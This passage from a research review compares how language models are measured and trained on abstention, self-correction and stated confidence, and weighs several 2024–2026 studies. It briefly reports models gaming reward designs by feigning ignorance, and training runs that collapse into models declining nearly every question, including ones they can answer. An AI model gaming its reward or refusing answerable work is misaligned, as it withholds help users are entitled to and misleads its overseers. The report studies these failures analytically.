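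Cacioli concludes that judging an answer afterwards and seeking help beforehand appear to be separate abilities. He acknowledges that the correlation can't establish this alone, and relies more on the results of individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had the highest withdraw delta but answered 98.6% of the questions in the sixth task directly, which he describes as monitoring without regulating.

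However, a model earns only half credit with a hint, even if it is certain to succeed, so it should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet's average score on this task was 0.91, which means answering directly was the right policy on most questions. A model that asked for more hints might simply have known less.

The correlation also compares a measure of whether a model picks out its errors (the withdraw delta) with a measure of how cautious it is overall (the share of direct answers). A fairer comparison would check whether each model asked for help on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

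*Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) reanalyses the battery's data to check whether a model's replies to the probes are informative enough to interpret. It finds that the probes before and after answering give inconsistent results for 12 of the 20 models. This is better evidence that the timing of the probe matters, although the two kinds of probe also offered different choices and came with different questions.

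### Are more accurate models worse at monitoring?

The battery's abstract describes the rankings by accuracy and by withdraw delta as "largely inverted". If that were right, someone who chose a model for its accuracy would usually get one that was bad at spotting its own errors.

The data don't support such a strong claim. Two rankings in exactly opposite order have a rank correlation of −1. Cacioli lists both ranks for only 12 of the 19 models he ranked, but however the other seven fill the remaining places, the rank correlation is between −0.27 and 0.04. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta and calls the two "approximately independent", which is the better description.

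Even a real inverse relationship might not mean that accurate models monitor themselves badly. The learning task contains six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models answered all six wrongly and kept every wrong answer. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each made fewer than six errors on the task, so they must be the other three. GLM-5 made exactly six errors, which must have been on the trick questions, so it had no ordinary errors to withdraw. A weaker model also gets easier questions wrong, and it has a better chance of noticing those errors.

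The inversion has since lost its main outside support. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) had reported that, among four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. The battery paper cites this finding as evidence that the inversion is real. Cacioli withdrew it in July 2026 because his grading program had failed to recognise right answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

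The grading error affected Mistral 7B, a wordy model, more than the others. Correcting it raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved the model from first to third in confidence quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and confidence quality on TriviaQA changed from −1 to −0.8, so the error had been enough to make the two rankings look exactly opposite. On Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, the correlation is zero. With only four models, neither the −0.8 nor the zero is much evidence of how the two measures are related.

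### One signal behind two scores

The same study contains what looks like the best evidence that two measures agree. Cacioli used average token probability as each model's confidence and calculated how much it reveals about whether an answer is right:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence)/H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when its confidence is unknown, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines it. Model C from the start of this section would score 0.30.

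He then had a program discard the half of each model's answers with the lowest token probability and measured how much more accurate the remaining answers were than the full set.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions | Gain from keeping the top half, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 26.3 points |
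| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 | 24.4 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 | between 17.4 and 24.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 | 17.4 points |

(The range for Mistral follows from its place in the reported order.)

On TriviaQA, metacognitive information and the gain rank the four models in the same order, a rank correlation of 1. The previous version of the paper reported 0.80, which still appears in an appendix. Two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

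The agreement is close to guaranteed, however, because both columns come from the same token probabilities and the same grades. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies of the top and bottom halves, so

gain = (accuracy of top half − accuracy of bottom half)/2.

For the base version of Llama 3, that is about (74.0 − 21.6)/2. The gain therefore measures how well token probability separates right answers from wrong ones, as metacognitive information does. The two formulas could disagree in unusual cases, but we should expect a near match.

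This experiment shows that informative token probabilities are useful to a program that applies a cut-off, as with Model C. The models themselves never declined anything, so the experiment did not test whether they would decline the right questions if left to choose. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that such choices can be much worse than a cut-off on token probability.

The models' order also changed between the two sets of questions. Mistral came last on Natural Questions, although the abstract describes Gemma 2 as the least informative on both sets. Even a single measure, taken in the same way, can therefore rank the same models differently on different questions.

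### Confidence scores that disagree with each other

In *The Metacognitive Probe*, a single-author preprint, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models five short tasks, two of which score stated confidence. If two such scores can put different models first, a mismatch between confidence and abstention is less surprising.

In one of these two, the models answer 24 questions with a number and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The score depends on the correlation between confidence and correctness, so it rewards discrimination. In the other, they answer 12 factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. That score starts from the Brier score and deducts points if their confidence hardly varies.

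| Model | Correlation task | Brier task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 62 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 81 | 53 |
| GLM-5 | 78 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73 | 57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72 | 62 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks first on one task and last on the other. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.4, which is compatible with no relationship, given that there are only eight models.

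On the second task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100% confidence on eleven questions and 95% on the twelfth. The grading program counted eight answers as right, but at least nine were, because it rejected the correct winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics over a middle initial the model had included. Oliveira set the limits for the deductions after seeing the data, but even without the deductions Flash would have scored only 60, compared with 88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flash's stated confidence hardly varied across these 12 questions, even if its exact score is not very meaningful.

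Flash's first place on the other task is less secure. Flash and Sonnet are practically tied, at 0.55 and 0.54, on the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which depends less on extreme values. GLM-5 has the lowest rank correlation of all eight models, 0.12, yet it beats Sonnet on the leaderboard, so changing the type of correlation is apparently enough to reorder the models.

Oliveira also gave some of the questions to 69 people and set a minimum level of agreement each task should reach. The Brier task met this standard on one of two statistics, and no other task met it on either. He presents the whole set as exploratory.

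A model's rank can depend as much on the prompt and the questions as on the formula used to score it. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) asked 33 models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions, and 20 of them had also taken Cacioli's battery. On the battery, three sizes of Gemma 3 passed a check that their decisions to keep or withdraw an answer were informative. On MMLU, the areas under the type-2 curve for their stated confidence were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 3 12B, which ranked eighth by withdraw delta, was one of the two at or near chance.

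Both the questions and the form of the reply changed, so this comparison can't show which was responsible. It also included too few errors from some models. Two accurate models, one of them Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking, kept 96% of their wrong answers on the battery but made only 24 and 27 errors. The *Atlas* leaves both unclassified because so few errors can't establish that a model keeps its answers regardless.

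*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it asked models to rate their prospects before a task. Ratings from the Gemini and Llama models it tested were more informative when the prompt asked about effort or several other aspects of the task, instead of confidence alone. The improvement did not carry over to the models' decisions to abstain.

### Two self-knowledge scores on the same questions

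*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because two of its 15 tests use the same 453 questions, drawn from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Each of 18 models attempted every question five times. One test scores how well calibrated a model's stated confidence is after it answers. The other has the model say, in a separate conversation, whether it knows how to solve the problem, and scores how often its "yes" or "no" matches whether it answered correctly.

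The paper classifies the first test as metacognition and the second as self-awareness. Its appendix lists each model's yes-or-no score and its average on three metacognition tests, one of which is calibration. Across the 18 models, the two correlate at about 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.34 to 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off has the best yes-or-no score, 66, and the second-worst metacognition average.

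This is only a rough guide to how calibration and the yes-or-no score are related, because the average also includes two other tests. In one, the model lists the facts it used to solve a problem. The other is a psychological questionnaire, on which a model can score higher by rating itself better on statements such as "I can deal with the problems". Across all 15 tests, which also cover topics such as social cues and planning, the correlations between pairs of tests range from −0.70 to 0.91.

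Park and colleagues' results exposed a weakness of simple agreement that the yes-or-no score shares, but here the weakness favours pessimistic models. A model that could solve 30% of these hard questions would score 70 by always replying "no", higher than any of the 18 models scored.

### Knowing one's own limits, or which questions are hard?

A model can get a good score for confidence without using any information specific to itself. Most models are more likely to get the capital of France right than the capital of a small Pacific island, so a model that stated high confidence on questions that sound easy and low confidence on questions that sound obscure would separate many of its right answers from its wrong ones. The same confidence ratings would also separate many of another model's right answers from its wrong ones.

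Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested how much of models' confidence is shared in this way. They took between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For each question, they asked 20 models for a single yes or no on whether they could answer it, and also had the same models attempt it.

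On the factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard. When two models disagreed, the one that said "yes" was usually the one that said "yes" more often overall. On SQuAD, a reading test used here without its passages to test general knowledge, one common factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models seemed to share a scale of difficulty and differ mainly in their threshold for saying "yes".

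Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs to look for knowledge specific to a model. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each knows its own limits, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. They tested this with a rank correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence is unrelated to which does better. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on OmniMath, a set of competition problems. When they compared only models with similar accuracy, even this small relationship disappeared.

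The apparent exception on MathBench, Moran and Whiting's name for a set of 500 mathematics problems, came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The average was 0.072 and persisted between equally accurate models, but the reasoning models had often solved the problem while deciding whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because they define metacognition as judging an ability without using it. It could count under this report's broader definition, since trying a problem is one way to monitor whether one can solve it, but it gives reasoning models an advantage in any test that asks for confidence beforehand.

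They also examined whether the questions that models expected to find hard were hard. On SQuAD, a question's position on the shared confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on the shared performance scale. The correlation fell to 0.23 after they removed questions on which more than 90% of the models agreed, in confidence or in performance.

Moran and Whiting write that the link between confidence and performance collapses across all benchmarks once the easiest and hardest questions are removed. Their table has a clear exception: when models that had solved a MathBench problem with extra help judged whether they could have managed without it, the correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.34. Part of the drop elsewhere would be expected for any correlation, because removing those questions leaves less variation to explain. The comparison of pairs is stronger evidence that models lack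 private knowledge of their limits.

In a further test, the researchers took a typical model for each benchmark, asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of "yes" replies to predict its success. They compared this prediction with one based on the average reply of all the models. The average was the better predictor in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the other. On SQuAD, the area under the curve for predicting Claude 3 Haiku's success was 0.62 using its own replies and 0.75 using all the models' replies.

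The study collects a yes or no before the model answers, so it can't capture doubt about a specific answer, which a model may have only after producing one. It might also miss information that self-correction uses, such as a contradiction between two lines of a calculation. For stated confidence, though, an evaluator should check whether a model predicts its own success better than other models predict it before crediting the model with self-knowledge.

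### A tendency that carries over

The models' readiness to commit to an answer was more consistent across benchmarks than their ability to pick out errors. Moran and Whiting found that models that often said "yes" on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

Other tests show the same tendency in this family. All four Gemini models in the battery kept nearly every answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated at least 95% confidence on every question in Oliveira's Brier task, and Gemini 3 Flash claimed knowledge most readily in the tests by Park and colleagues. AwarenessBench provides a counterexample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first there, and on such hard questions it could hardly have done so without often replying "no".

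The tendency also doesn't necessarily last from one model generation to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, leads AA-Omniscience on net score partly because it gives few wrong answers.

Two measures can rank models in the same order simply because some models are consistently more cautious than others. Suppose every model were equally good at telling which questions were hard, but some were less cautious. Those models would decline less often and probably state higher confidence. Rankings by abstention rate and by average confidence would then match, even though no model knew its limits better than another.

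### Testing the same models on everything

None of these studies ranks a set of models on abstention, self-correction and stated confidence using the same questions. The benchmark in *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, comes closest. Its seven tasks test whether a model monitors its uncertainty, acts on it by abstaining, changing strategy or correcting errors, and learns from feedback. The researchers gave the tasks to 12 leading models and 460 people.

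According to their summary, accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and highly accurate models often approved their own errors. Most models gave usable confidence estimates but did not act sensibly on them. Only one model was both well calibrated and rational in its betting. People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were too afraid of losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification.

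These findings would support the idea that different models do best on different measures. Petrova and colleagues have so far published only a summary and say a preprint is forthcoming. In the summary, they do not name the models or report correlations between tasks, so it is too early to say how much the rankings differ or how certain the differences are.

Noise alone could produce much of the disagreement in the other studies. If two scores measure the same ability imperfectly, the expected correlation between them is roughly

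true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

where reliability is the correlation between a score and a repeat of the same test. Two scores with a reliability of 0.5 would have a correlation of only about 0.5 even if they measured exactly the same thing. With 20 models, chance could then easily produce any figure from about 0.1 to 0.8. The battery's interval for judging answers afterwards and seeking help beforehand, −0.29 to 0.57, includes 0.5. It is therefore compatible with two separate abilities and also with one ability measured badly.

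Repeating each test would show how reliable it is, and larger question sets would give accurate models more errors to catch. Adding models is harder, because detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent models, and models from the same developer are not fully independent. Oliveira estimates that his eight models represent only about five separate lines of training.

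## Which ways of building and training a model raise each score?

Comparing a model before and after training avoids the problem of having too few independent models. If two scores measure the same ability, training that raises one should usually raise the other. When it doesn't, the scores may measure different abilities, or the model may have learned only a habit tied to one kind of prompt.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

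Park and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind. Their method, called ESMA, trains on the paired questions from their TriviaQA test, one asking for the answer and the other asking whether the model knows it. It makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on both replies, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best. Then it repeats the process. The reward depends on the two replies together:

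| | Says "yes, I know" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

The table is designed to keep a model from pretending not to know an answer. If the reward counted only whether the two replies matched, a model could earn the full reward by never giving an answer and always saying "no". When Park and colleagues tried that reward, the model did this. Under the joint reward, a model that knows the answer earns 2 points by giving it and saying "yes", but only 1 by pretending not to know.

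Subtracting 1 from every cell gives +1 for a right answer with "yes", −1 for a wrong answer with "yes", and 0 for "no". These are the net scores for abstention at a threshold of 0.5, with "no" in place of declining. ESMA's reward is therefore close to a reward for good abstention, except that the model answers the question either way.

The method raised type-2 d′, which measures how well "yes" and "no" separate right answers from wrong ones, in all five small models.

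| Model | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5% → 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7% → 55.6% |

According to the published rates, the smallest Qwen model responded "yes" to about 58% of the questions it got right, both before and after training. Among the questions it got wrong, the share of "yes" responses fell from 50% to 23%.

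Some of that gain may have come from better use of information the model already had. Before training, the probability it assigned to "yes" had an area under the type-2 curve of 0.67. That area normally corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, but the model's written replies had a d′ of 0.20. Training raised the area to 0.75. In the two larger Qwen models, the written replies already matched the probabilities before training, and both improved together.

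Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Moran and Whiting object that models may only recognise which questions are hard for everyone, but general difficulty can't easily explain this rise, because what the model knew depended on which half it had been taught. The model might have recognised questions it had seen before, but that is still information about its own history.

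### Does the training carry over?

Park and colleagues also told the trained Qwen models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, using a prompt that wasn't part of ESMA. They counted how often three things agreed: whether the model's original answer was right, whether it had said it knew, and whether it answered under the new prompt.

Agreement rose from 31% to 46% for the 1.5B model, from 29% to 60% for the 3B model, and from 35% to 55% for the 7B model. The 3B result is the most convincing because it exceeds what that model would have scored by always saying "yes" and always answering (51%) or by always saying "no" and always declining (49%). The other two models scored below what a blanket policy could achieve. Still, training on one kind of reply changed another in the expected direction, which counts in favour of a shared ability.

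Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The researchers applied R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to decline questions outside its apparent knowledge, to the 1.5B base model. The model's average precision, the score R-Tuning is designed to improve, rose from 15% to 93%. But its type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so it was slightly more likely to claim knowledge when it was wrong than when it was right.

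That negative value may mean little, because the trained model probably said "no" to nearly everything, leaving few "yes" replies from which to calculate d′. Its accuracy had fallen from 43% to 21%, so always saying "no" would have matched its own results 79% of the time, and its actual replies matched them 78% of the time. The experiment shows that abstention training can make a model say "no" indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that better abstention and better self-knowledge are unrelated.

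Calibration training cut the expected calibration error of the three Qwen models from 61–80 points to 2–8. It raised type-2 d′ by only 0.12–0.23, compared with 0.30–0.73 under ESMA, so most of the improvement in calibration evidently came from lowering average confidence to the right level.

### Rewarding a model for declining

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) put the penalty for errors into reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away λ points for an error. They trained a separate version of Qwen3.5-4B for each value of λ and tested each version on 2,538 hard competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts per problem.

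| Penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 attempts. About a quarter of the improvement came from fewer badly formatted replies, which count as wrong. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 avoided another 2.5 errors per 100 attempts but lost 19 right answers, which is worthwhile only if the penalty reflects how harmful an error really is.

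How well each version did depended on the penalty, so a developer would have to choose one in advance. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate moved by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate versions. Like the models Moon tested, it made little use of the stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each version's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they report results, which probably inflates those results slightly.

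*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the reward for abstaining moves a model along the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

The models' reasoning suggests that they sometimes abstained because of effort or time rather than their chance of being right. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues examined, models trained on logic puzzles mentioned effort or time, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". The prompt had told the models to decline if they couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens, so a long search may have become a cue for abstaining. The version with a penalty of 10 declined one puzzle 72% of the time, although the version with no penalty got it right every time.

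### When a model stops answering

At a penalty of 20, the puzzle model declined everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse even with a penalty of 1. An ideal decision-maker would keep answering the questions it knew, so the collapse must come from how the training works.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation. Developers usually add an anchor to this kind of training, a penalty that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a. The reward and the anchor each push that probability up or down, but both pushes contain the same factor:

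a × (1 − a).

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering and the pull back towards the original model therefore both weaken as the model answers less often, which is when they are needed.

The collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average and that the questions share the part of the model that decides whether to answer. The many hard questions then make the model less likely to answer the easy ones too. Che and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setup, a model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse.

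Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained in three runs on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01 on 500 held-out questions of the kind it had answered well. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control version that ignored the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.

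The average reward rises towards zero as a model stops making errors, so a developer who watched only that curve would think the model was improving. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed there for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions. The experiments used a mix of questions on which answering everything gives a negative average reward, and they restricted the first token of each reply to a choice between answering and refusing. Whether models that refuse in free-form text collapse in the same way is untested.

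Their condition roughly fits the results of Mohamadi and colleagues. The puzzle model trained without a penalty reached about 84% accuracy, which is below the thresholds implied by penalties of 10 and 20. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% and then fell to 10%. With a penalty of 20, it stayed high. But the model was presumably less accurate early in training, so the condition may also have held at lower penalties.

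A common training method, GRPO, can also change the threshold for answering. It samples several replies to a question and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. If only one reply attempts an answer, its rescaled reward depends on whether the answer was right, but not on the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that training then behaves as if the penalty for an error were one point. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82 but the effective one is 0.5.

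### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training, rewarding it for accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only afterwards. An earlier method, RLCR, from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, already rewards confidence in this way. It gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

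p² − (q − p)².

The best policy is to state q = p and give the answer with the highest p. The point for being right is essential because without it, the expected reward would be −p × (1 − p) − (q − p)². A model with a 30% chance of being right could then do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would again be feigned ignorance, but with perfect calibration.

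Mohamadi and colleagues trained their own version of RLCR on the same MATH problems and had a program decline to answer whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. The last column shows how many more points per 100 attempts the matching version of reinforced hesitation scored.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Lead of reinforced hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
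| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 18.6 |

Training for confidence therefore also produced useful abstention, as long as a program decided when to abstain. One model came close to several specialist models at low penalties. At the highest penalty it fell well behind, losing many right answers because their stated confidence was too low. Results barely changed between thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83, which suggests that the model rarely stated a confidence in that range. Models' tendency to cluster their stated confidence on a few numbers, which Dai and Wang found, may limit this approach more than poor monitoring does. This comparison comes from the team that developed the competing method, and an independent team might have tuned RLCR differently.

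Che and colleagues tested a related reward with twice the weight on being right. In the 1.5B model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. But a model that is right 69% of the time and always gives 69% as its confidence would score 0.21. If both figures cover the same answers, greater accuracy could account for the whole improvement. The same problem applies to the 7B model's much better score of 0.05, since a model with its 94% accuracy would score 0.06 by always giving 94%. The researchers also used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's activations, so their results don't measure confidence stated in words.

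### Training a model to revise

The best-known attempt to train self-correction is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers each problem twice. In the first stage of training, it learns to give better second answers while its first answers stay close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

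Before SCoRe training, reviewing its own answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, review raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The break rate, the share of right answers that review made wrong, fell from about 30% to 2%. The repair rate, the share of wrong answers that review corrected, rose only from about 10% to 15%, so most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone. A model could learn to do that by becoming reluctant to change any answer, but the higher repair rate shows that SCoRe did more than make the model reluctant.

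Later evidence is more limited and comes mainly from Tsui's fine-tuning on examples of corrections. Neither study tested whether a model trained to revise also abstains on the right questions or states more accurate confidence, so the most useful experiment for comparing self-correction with the other two measures has not been done.

Mohamadi and colleagues took their puzzle model with a penalty of 1 and, whenever it declined to answer, asked it again, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but wrong answers also rose, from about 3% to 7%. This shows that abstention can work as a signal to spend more effort, and that the model could solve many of the puzzles it had declined. It isn't self-correction, because the model had no earlier answer to revise.

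### Does long reasoning help?

Long reasoning hides corrections from a later review, and it also seems to have made earlier models worse at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Because the test includes unanswerable questions, the result may not apply to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know.

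Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models from roughly the same period on 1,273 medical questions, each with an "I don't know" option, under five scoring conditions. No model chose that option in about 70,000 replies. Reasoning models responded no more to penalties than the others did. On a word problem with a penalty of 5 for errors, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", but then gave a wrong number.

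However, long reasoning doesn't rule out abstention. The models trained with reinforced hesitation also reasoned at length, and they learned to decline to answer once training penalized errors. Repeating the AbstentionBench comparison on the leading models of 2026 would require access to each model before its reasoning training, which outsiders generally lack. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience shows that a current model can be selective, but not what made it selective.

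### A selector outside the model

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to select which answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They collected 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions, graded them, and trained a separate copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, to predict which were right. The selector's only inputs are the question and the proposed answer.

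The table averages results at thresholds of t = 0.65 and t = 0.85. Scores are in points per 100 questions, where a right answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t. Of the four reinforcement-learning variants, the table shows only the one with the best average score.

| Method | Answered, TriviaQA | Wrong among those | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
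| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Filter on the model's calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | −1.2 |

The selector released more answers than the filter and made fewer errors. It also ranked answers better, with an area under the curve of 0.85 compared with the filter's 0.78. Adjusting the filter with the same 8,000 grades did not help, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that the original P(True) score did not capture.

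On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, the selector still scored lower than it would have by declining every question. Moon's external threshold failed similarly when he moved it between datasets.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced errors compared with the prompt alone, but the differences between its variants were too uncertain to show which design works best. Part of the difficulty was that when all eight sampled replies to a question attempted an answer, the stated threshold lowered every reward equally, so the model could learn nothing from it. Che and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, in that the model stopped attempting answers altogether.

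It is unclear whose metacognition the selector's score measures. The answering model is unchanged, so without the selector, users would see as many errors as before. The selector comes from the same base model, but it learned to predict errors by training on thousands of graded examples. Terven and colleagues did not test whether it judges another model's answers equally well. If it does, it would be better described as a general fact-checker than as self-knowledge.

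The score of the whole system is what matters to a user. An evaluator making a claim about the model should also report the score without the selector, as in the comparison between MIRROR's external program and the models' own decisions. Prompts can also make it harder to separate the model's score from the system's. Without any training, the full prompt that Zong and colleagues used made their "GPT-5 mini" slightly worse than a confidence cut-off at choosing which answers to withhold, but reduced calibration error from 17 points to 10.

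### The designs side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

| Design | Abstention | Self-correction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to say whether it knows (ESMA) | Improved on an untrained prompt; clearest in one of three small models | Unknown | Better discrimination in five small models |
| Trained to decline (reinforced hesitation, R-Tuning) | Fewer errors, but a risk of declining everything | Unknown | No gain in one small and doubtful test |
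| Rewarded for accurate confidence (RLCR and calibration training) | Good with an external threshold; weak at high penalties | Unknown | Much better calibration and slightly better discrimination after calibration training |
| Trained to revise (SCoRe) | Unknown | Improved, mainly through a lower break rate | Unknown |
| Long reasoning | Worse on unanswerable questions in models up to 2025; unknown for the leading 2026 models | Corrects more errors before answering, which a later review misses | Effect of the training itself unknown |
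| External selector | Better on familiar questions; worse than declining everything on a second dataset | Unknown for a trained selector | Better scores from the selector; the model's own confidence unchanged |
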